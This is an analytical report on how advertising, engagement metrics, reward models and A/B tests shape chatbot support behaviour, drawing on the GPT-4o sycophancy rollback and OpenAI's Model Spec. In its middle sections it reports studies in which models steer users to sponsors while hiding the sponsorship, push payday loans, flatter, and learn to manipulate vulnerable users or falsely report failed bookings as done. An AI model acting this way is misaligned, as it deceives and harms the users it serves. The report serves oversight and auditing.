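Longer conversations become profitable when advertising brings in more per message than a message costs, which here requires more than 10 cents per ad. Cheaper computing can also make them profitable. If the cost of a message fell to half a cent, the loss of 0.2 cents per message in the weak market would become a profit of 0.3 cents. The company would then gain from longer conversations without having changed any policy. Under the flat fee, cheaper computing only reduces the loss on each extra message. In the strong market, a user who sees ads becomes more profitable than a subscriber at about 1,333 messages a month.

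OpenAI is probably a long way from that crossover with most users. Its ad revenue was running at an annual rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, and it has more than a billion weekly users, so ads bring in an average of less than 25 cents per user per month. That average includes many users who see no ads, such as paying subscribers on the higher tiers and people in many countries. But OpenAI does offer messages in exchange for ads, since free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

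The table also leaves out how long subscribers stay. A subscriber who sends 300 messages a month brings in $17 a month. If there is a 10% chance each month that she cancels, she stays for ten months on average and brings in $170. Suppose the company makes the chatbot more habit-forming, so that she sends 600 messages a month and her chance of cancelling falls to 5%. She then brings in only $14 a month but stays for 20 months on average, for a total of $280. The company loses money on each extra message but earns more overall as long as her monthly chance of cancelling falls below about 8.2%. With a flat fee, the company therefore benefits from whatever makes people renew, whether that is good advice or a feeling that they couldn't manage without the chatbot.

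### The customer at the margin

A company usually has to choose one default manner for a very large number of people. The economist Michael Spence worked out whose tastes it would follow in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). Take a firm with some market power that sells *x* subscriptions at a single price. If it improves the product slightly, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal subscriber, the one who is barely willing to pay. It then collects that increase from everyone. The firm keeps improving quality until:

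*x* × value of a further improvement to the marginal subscriber = cost of the improvement

For the same number of subscribers, the combined gain to the firm and its customers is greatest when:

*x* × value of a further improvement to the average subscriber = cost of the improvement

Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month, and the company considers having its chatbot wind down conversations late at night. The change costs nothing to make and is worth $2 a month to the average subscriber. But the subscribers closest to cancelling find it cold and would pay $1 less. To keep them, the company would have to cut the price to $19 and lose $1,000 a month. It therefore rejects a change worth $2,000 a month to its users.

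The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If the subscribers closest to cancelling are tired of flattery, the company has a reason to tone it down even though its most devoted users enjoy it. An assessor therefore needs to know who is about to leave and what would keep them. Letting users choose the tone, or charging different groups different prices, weakens Spence's result. A free product has no price to adjust, and its marginal customer is someone deciding whether to open the app again today.

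### Advertising and agents in late 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads with American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, prevent them from influencing those answers, and keep conversations hidden from advertisers. By the end of August, the ad business operated in more than 40 countries and had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that this figure was $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Annualised figures project a full year's revenue from a recent period's sales, so a single shopping day may account for much of the $3 billion. Axios reported that the advertising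 group WPP Media expects ads in generative AI to reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030.

OpenAI keeps ads out of many supportive conversations. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, bars them where a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or significant mental distress, and where a real person is vulnerable for reasons such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress. A passing mention of such a problem doesn't necessarily rule out ads. The woman whose partner has moved out should therefore see no ads during her conversation at one in the morning, but she might see one the next day if she asks for weekend trip ideas and mentions that she is newly single.

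This rule removes the most direct reward for prolonging someone's distress. On the free tier, however, such conversations now cost OpenAI money without earning any, which gives it some reason to steer people towards other subjects or to define vulnerability narrowly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) expresses doubt that a model can reliably identify sensitive conversations. The placement rules govern where an ad appears, but OpenAI's system may also choose ads using information from the user's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. An assessor should ask whether what a user confides in one conversation can affect the ads they see later.

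OpenAI also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A company could keep that promise and still work hard to bring people back every day. In an essay that DT Next reprinted, the former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig pointed to reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, and argued that advertising would weaken its principles as it had weakened Facebook's.

Meta can profit from a conversation without placing an ad in it. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads across its apps (Meta, 2025). Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* found that the revised Facebook policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as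 health, religion or politics to show ads, but heartbreak and loneliness don't clearly fall under any of these. Under this model, a message is valuable if it reveals a need, so a chatbot that encourages people to open up helps the advertising business even if they talk only briefly.

Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude. Its article *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It says it will explain its reasons openly if it has to revisit the decision on ads. The argument against advertising is sound, but it also suits a company that competes with OpenAI for subscribers, and it does not address the pressure to win renewals.

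The newest consumer products are agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that suggests ideas without waiting for a request. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). Sunny's *Meta's Muse AI* reports that he wants to earn the money through transaction fees and subscriptions. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) lists the price of access to Muse's stronger model as $20 to $100 a month. OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers in December, Fortune reported, and they can also make purchases.

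When the company charges a transaction fee, a message earns money only if a purchase follows, and the users who matter most to the company are those who let the agent spend for them. If the woman tells such an agent that she can't face the weekend alone, offering to book her a hotel could earn the company a fee, but suggesting that she stay with her sister would not.

### How models treat users when a sponsor is involved

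In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what 23 models do as flight-booking assistants when a deployer asks them to favour a sponsor. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. It faced this choice 100 times for each combination of reasoning setting and customer wealth.

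Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). In another test, the customer asked for a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Telling a model to put the customer first often helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

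One of their experiments comes close to a support conversation. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the loans at most 1% of the time, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time. The commercial instruction therefore doesn't make the harmful reply inevitable, and a deployer's choice of model can greatly affect how often it occurs.

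*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models promoted payday loans even more often than in the original study, in 958 of 1,000 trials on the open-weight models and all 200 trials on the OpenAI ones. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and similar phrases, which slightly overstates the rate. Asking for a table protects shoppers well, but someone seeking comfort has no list of options to compare and may not realise that anything is for sale.

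Models' recommendations matter only if people follow them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an eBook catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the share of the named books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no steering as zero.

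| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

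Moving from search to chat made little difference until the chatbot began to persuade. The labels lowered its success by about six points, a difference that could be due to chance. A regulator who required only labelling would therefore be relying on a measure that barely worked here.

These results don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers, because the researchers wrote sponsors into the instructions, whereas OpenAI says its ads run separately from its answers. The results are more relevant to a deployer that rents a model and writes its own system prompt, because a few sentences in that prompt were enough to change the advice. They also concern flights, loans and books, where the sponsor's gain is easy to see. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a subtler case, in which a shopping agent asks questions that favour a seller before it recommends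 anything. A chatbot could do something similar in a supportive conversation by asking mostly about problems that a sponsor claims to solve.

### When the market rewards better support

Companies can also lose money by treating users badly. Subscribers can cancel every month, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they stop using a product altogether once it does them more harm than good. Social networks can survive a bad reputation because people stay where their friends are, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often need users to have a good experience to survive, so a far-sighted company would give some weight to users' welfare. OpenAI's advertising managers say they rank user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots,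 OpenAI faces test of trust*.

Subscription renewals can support the argument that good support is good business. Suppose the chatbot helps the woman through her worst week and encourages her to see her sister. She then keeps her subscription for two years to plan meals and trips, sending 50 messages a month. At the costs assumed earlier, she brings in $468, compared with $280 from the version that was hard to put down. This works for a general assistant because it has other uses once she feels better. A companion app may have no other use, so a user who recovers or finds a partner may cancel. The argument is therefore more plausible for ChatGPT or Claude than for an app that sells only the relationship.

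It also requires users to notice a harm, connect it with the chatbot and have a better alternative. They can do this when a chatbot gives them a crisis-line number that doesn't work, or drafts a message that goes badly wrong. Press coverage can alert people who were never harmed. Psychiatric Times' *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025) recounts that OpenAI introduced a safer model after public scrutiny of its more flattering predecessor, then relaxed some of the protections when users complained that it felt colder. The commentary concludes that growth takes priority over safety whenever the two conflict. One company's year is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the scrutiny did have an effect. But the complaints came from users, and a company that listened only to them would have learned that a warmer chatbot sells better.

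Slow harms are much harder for users to detect. The woman can't compare her month with the one she would have had if she had rung her sister on the first night. If the chatbot has changed what she wants, she may not see the month as a loss. The people who miss her can't cancel her subscription. A chatbot that remembers months of private conversations is also harder to replace than one that starts afresh, particularly for someone in distress who would have to explain everything again.

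In the eBook experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, and participants in all the chat conditions were more satisfied than those who used search. A company looking at these ratings would have seen no problem. That may have been partly correct, since people who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Unnoticed steering isn't always harmful, but ratings and cancellations won't reveal when it is.

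Competition can make this worse. Companies compete on what customers can judge for themselves, such as price, speed and how kind a chatbot seems after ten minutes. A company that spends money on effects that take six months to appear may lose customers to one that doesn't. An assessor can test the market argument at a particular company by checking whether users who fare badly are more likely to leave. If they stay at least as long as everyone else, the threat of cancellation isn't protecting them.

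## Tracing how business metrics enter training and product tests

Ratings and renewals can miss harms that develop slowly, yet companies use such figures to decide how the next version of a chatbot behaves. They can train the model on replies that users rated highly. They can also build several finished versions, give each to a sample of users, and release the one with the best results. An assessor has to check both practices, because a company that trains only on expert judgement may still choose which version to release by how many users return.

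### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers call the model that grades replies during training a reward model. It gives each reply a score, *r*. In the most common design, the company fits the scores so that, for any two replies A and B:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If people choose A 60% of the time, A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. The company then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with:

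Objective = average *r* − *β* × KL(new model, original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the original ones. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The number *β* sets how much drift costs. If training continued until the objective could rise no further, the probability of each reply would be proportional to:

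Original probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

Suppose the woman whose partner has moved out asks whether he will regret it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the original model flatters her 30% of the time and answers frankly 70% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering reply, but only by 60% to 40%.

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
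| 0.1 | 96% |

Nobody in this example asked for flattery, and four in ten raters preferred the frank reply. But if the penalty for departing from the original model is weak, the chatbot learns to flatter nearly everyone, because training favours the higher-scoring reply even when the margin is narrow. Companies usually stop training well short of this extreme and combine several reward models, so a slight preference among raters doesn't have to lead to near-universal flattery.

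The reward model also has no information about why people liked a reply. They may have wanted kindness and accepted the flattery that came with it. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* says sycophancy can result from taking helpfulness to an extreme, since assuming that users are right is an easy way to seem helpful. And people usually rate advice before acting on it.

### Training on engagement at Chai and Meta

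Chai Research runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers built a reward model from the app's own records, without needing ratings. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it and as bad if the conversation stopped there. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

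This changed the chatbot's behaviour without retraining it, so a company that did the same could truthfully say that it had never trained its chatbot on engagement. If one draft in five ends with a hook, and the reward model always scores those drafts highest, choosing the top-scoring of four drafts raises the share of replies with hooks from 20% to 59%. Choosing from 16 drafts raises it to 97%.

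The selected replies lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Irvine and colleagues compared three definitions of a good reply in a thirty-day test on new users. The changes below are relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
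| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The definition that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so even a company that cares only about growth has reason not to maximise talking time. However, because the experiment measured engagement, it can't show whether the people who stayed were better off. The paper is also rough, and some of its results are still marked with a placeholder X. It remains important because it showed how easily a company can turn ordinary usage records into a reward.

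Meta tried a related method on its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can give a reply a heart, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They make a fair criticism of the usual approach, which is that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

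The engineers chose hearts partly because of retention. When the share of a new user's replies that got hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't prove that hearts bring people back. Retention was never itself the reward, but it influenced the training because the engineers used it to help decide what to reward.

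Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same but varying the weight on hearts. They then tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
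| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to roughly 1.3 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. The moderate version's gain could be due to chance, because it only just reached statistical significance and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship, and the tone became more "positive and bubbly". The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The engineers relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

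People often give a heart as they leave, so the aggressive version learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one pair of replies to a user having a bad day, the higher-scoring reply left out the closing question "What's on your mind?" and offered a list of resources. Some users would welcome the list, while others would feel dismissed. An assessor shouldn't assume that a reward linked to retention will prolong conversations, since this one cut some of them short.

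### Warmth that brings agreement with it

Companies also train for warmth directly, since many users want it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer changes the substance of its answers. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

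The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as before, so a company that relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so training in general didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Telling a model to be warm through the system prompt lowered accuracy less, and less consistently, which is relevant to deployers that rent the models they use.

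The study has two weaknesses as evidence about support. First, most questions about grief or a break-up have no answer that a researcher can mark as wrong. Second, the warm rewriting included "validating language", which may itself have caused some of the agreement. The result shows that warmth can bring sycophancy by default, but a company might still be able to avoid this by training for accuracy at the same time.

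### Learning which users to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on user ratings can teach a model to treat a vulnerable minority differently from other users. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on approval or disapproval from a second language model that played the users.

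In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

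Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave this model about the same scores as before training. The obvious remedies also disappointed:

- Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a travel-booking setting, where the model had learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, the filter taught it to talk users out of booking instead.

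When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An auditor who asks a chatbot to explain a reply may therefore hear that it was meant to help the user, when the chatbot learned to reply that way because users rewarded such replies.

These simulated users approved of harmful replies far more reliably than real people would, and the basic set-up had no competing reward to restrain the model. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can do, but provides little evidence of how often it happens in real products. Still, the danger is specific to user ratings, because a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will grade it but has a good deal about the user it is talking to, especially if it has a memory feature. Meta's tests would probably not have revealed targeting, since Han and colleagues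 broke their results down by type of conversation, not by type of user.

### Choosing between finished versions

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Random assignment makes this a reliable way to find out which version brings more people back, but not why they come back.

Choosing between models by a business metric can produce sycophancy even if no reward in training favours it. Suppose a company builds five candidates that differ by chance in how much they flatter, and flattery correlates at 0.5 with the rate at which users return. The candidate with the highest return rate will, on average, flatter 0.58 standard deviations more than the average candidate. If the company builds each new batch from the last winner and the spread stays the same, five rounds will raise flattery by about 2.9 standard deviations. OpenAI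 made that many major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Only about one in 500 candidates built like the first batch would flatter as much as the final winner.

Retention is more likely to enter through product tests than through training. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a reward model's predictions of heart reactions and the actual changes in ten earlier tests, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. A company can train on quick reactions and then use return rates to choose among the resulting models. Han and colleagues suggest blocking releases that are predicted to earn fewer hearts, though only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Such a rule could stop a company from making its chatbot less flattering.

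### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both routes played a part in the best-documented case. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

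OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

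OpenAI also explained why its checks failed. The model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

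The New York Times gave a more detailed account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them down by scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

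HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team found that HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that after the public complaints, staff concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

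The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ in ways that an auditor would want to resolve:

- OpenAI says that its A/B tests look at usage patterns in general, but its posts don't say that return rates favoured this version. That claim comes from the four employees.
- OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, whereas three employees describe a channel devoted to it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. The dated messages would settle it.
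- OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. That version, known as GG, dated from March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the recent updates that chief executive Sam Altman himself called "too sycophant-y and annoying". They report that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o, but a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima says the restored model was still sycophantic. The report adds that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of replies, and that people inside the company credited the model with large jumps in daily users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, after an earlier attempt failed.

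The test users liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it within days. One likely reason is that each test user saw flattery about their own ideas, while the public saw screenshots of the chatbot praising everyone's. A compliment means less when people learn that the chatbot also praised a proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". The complaints served as a crude version of the disclosure test described earlier, which the A/B test couldn't provide.

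OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but their value depends on whether the company follows them when a popular version is ready and a competitor is gaining ground.

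### What OpenAI says it measures

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The company also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the April update and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

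According to the same statement, OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Returning does show this when someone brings a new spreadsheet, but it is weaker evidence when someone returns every night at one in the morning and may be becoming dependent. Monthly return is less prone to this problem than daily return, because a person can come back once a month without having formed a habit.

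Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that daily use has mattered a great deal to the company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, a controversial move among staff who didn't see why usage mattered. In October 2025, according to four employees, he declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman called a "code red" over competition from Google and told the company to pause side projects, such as its video generator, for eight weeks.

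None of this contradicts the August statement, in which OpenAI said that it watches, among other things, whether users return daily. A growth target also isn't a reward signal, and a company can meet one by making its chatbot faster or better at homework. But the target shows that the people who choose between versions were under pressure to deliver growth, only months after a version with better return rates had turned out to be a mistake.

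### A launch rule that approves harm to one user in a hundred

Suppose a company launches any chatbot version that reliably raises the share of users who return the following week. It tests a new version on a million people and compares them with a million who keep the old one. The new version is slightly better for 99% of users but seriously harms the other 1%, for instance by encouraging delusions. The harmed users might become dependent on the chatbot or stop using it. These figures are invented.

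| Users | Old version | New version, if harmed users become dependent | New version, if harmed users quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 unharmed | 60% return | 61% return | 61% return |
| 10,000 harmed | 60% return | 95% return | 0% return |
| All | 60% return | 61.34% return | 60.39% return |

Under the rule, the company would approve the new version in both cases. In a test of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.14 points, so the company would regard either gain as real. The harmed users account for about a quarter of the improvement if they become dependent, and if they all leave, the small gain among everyone else still outweighs the loss. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when HH was released, so 1% would be five million people.

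Relying on expert testers wouldn't necessarily help. Testers noticed HH because it flattered everyone, including them. If a version harms only one person in a hundred, a team of 20 testers drawn at random from users has an 82% chance of including nobody it would harm. Staff who test chatbots for a living are probably less vulnerable than average, so they would be even more likely to miss the problem.

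The company could catch the harm by measuring it directly and setting a separate limit that gains elsewhere can't offset. Ten thousand harmed users are easy to find in a sample of a million if someone looks for them. The limit has to account for severity, because almost any change to a product with this many users makes it worse for some of them. If the harm is a mild annoyance, launching may be right. But if each harmed user loses more than 99 others gain combined, the version makes users worse off overall while the company's figures improve.

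### Records an assessor should request

The assessor should first request a complete list of the reward signals behind the current version, including their weights, where the data came from and what changed since the last version. The list should cover any system that picks among drafts before the user sees a reply, as Chai's did. The assessor should also ask why the company chose each signal. Meta, for example, chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention.

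The assessor should take the launch criteria from documents written before the test began, because otherwise the company can decide afterwards which results count. The assessor also needs the results for every version tested, including rejected ones, to see whether the company repeatedly passed over versions that flattered users less and brought fewer people back. Besides averages, the assessor needs to know how long the test ran and to see separate results for the heaviest users, for late-night use and for people who showed signs of distress. If the company collects no data on these groups, it can't know whether its launch rule harms them.

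Finally, the assessor should find out who can stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite testers' doubts, and neither its posts nor the Times investigation identifies who made that decision. The company should say which people or teams hold a veto, on what grounds they can use it, who can overrule them, and whether their pay or promotion depends on growth. It should also produce the written objections to recent releases and the replies. The most useful record would be of a version that did well in its A/B test but was blocked because of how it treated users.

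## Identifying who decides what counts as appropriate support

People who can stop a release need a standard for judging its support behaviour, usually the company's own behaviour specification. Developers around the world have begun to publish these documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Each company therefore chooses what its specification covers and who may override it.

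An assessor learns more from a specification's rules about authority than from the virtues it lists. Those rules determine whose instructions take priority in a conflict, which protections a deployer can switch off, whether the company's own interests count, and who can change the specification. For example, a promise of honesty protects users much less if any deployer can cancel it.

Suppose a man who lives alone has been talking to a chatbot for two hours. He writes that he feels lonely, says goodnight, and a minute later asks the chatbot to persuade him to stay. His goodnight and his request conflict, and he may not mean either very seriously. The deployer may also have instructed the chatbot, perhaps in the system prompt, to plead with anyone who says goodbye.

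### OpenAI's chain of command

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower level, and within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one. OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer".

| Level | Who gives the instructions | Who can override them | Example relevant to support |
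|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | Don't engage users in a relationship that undermines their capacity or desire for human ones. |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age. |
| Developer | The deployer, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the deployer can change the defaults | Inform users about medical or legal matters without giving definitive advice. |
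| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Anyone higher up; users and deployers can change the defaults explicitly | Don't flatter, don't lie, and respond to distress with empathy. |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Anyone, even by implication | Express uncertainty in ordinary language. |

The rule about human relationships is at root level, so no deployer can remove it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who feels a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the chatbot offers to talk and asks what would help. In the rejected reply, it says that it wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. In another example, a user is thinking of giving up on their friends, and the chatbot suggests relying on it instead in the rejected reply.

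The rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec is only at user level, so a deployer can override it with an explicit instruction. Under the rule, the model should not change its factual answers to suit the user's opinion, and should act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for criticism. OpenAI promises that customisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override anything above guideline level. It encourages its business customers to do the same but doesn't require it. An auditor who finds the rule in the Spec therefore still has to check which product the user was talking to.

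OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that deployers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may penalize a deployer whose chatbot refuses too often, but it does little to protect people from a chatbot that flatters them, because flattery can win customers.

### The company's own interests

One of OpenAI's three stated goals in the Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these goals should help resolve ambiguity but aren't direct instructions to the model. The Spec also includes OpenAI among the parties whose likely wishes the model should consider when it interprets an instruction. OpenAI's interest in avoiding blame can therefore influence a reply when the rules are unclear.

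The company's interest in avoiding legal risk often coincides with the user's interest, since a user's death is a disaster for the user first. The two diverge when a cautious reply protects the company better than it helps the user. When a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI rules out the crudest reply of this kind, which merely says the chatbot isn't a therapist and gives a hotline number. Under its mental-health rule, the model must also never change the subject or quit the conversation.

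A root-level rule forbids OpenAI's model to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI's benefit. In the rule's example, the model tells a user with little money that the free plan may be enough. In a March 2026 essay, OpenAI says the section containing this rule also commits the company not to optimise replies for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but that phrase doesn't appear in the section's October 2025 text. The commitment is useful, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

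### The goodnight under OpenAI's rules

The lonely man's goodnight and his later request to be persuaded to stay have the same authority, so the request wins. OpenAI's ordering therefore favours his wish to stay up over his earlier decision to leave, regardless of which he would endorse in the morning. The model could give him a playful reason to stay or suggest something to talk about. It shouldn't say it would be sad without him, because that counts as escalating closeness under the Spec. However, the rule applies to closeness that the model starts, and here he has asked for some.

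The root-level rule concerns a pattern over many nights. A hundred late nights might undermine someone's friendships, though a single one hardly would, so a model without access to the earlier nights has no good way to apply the rule.

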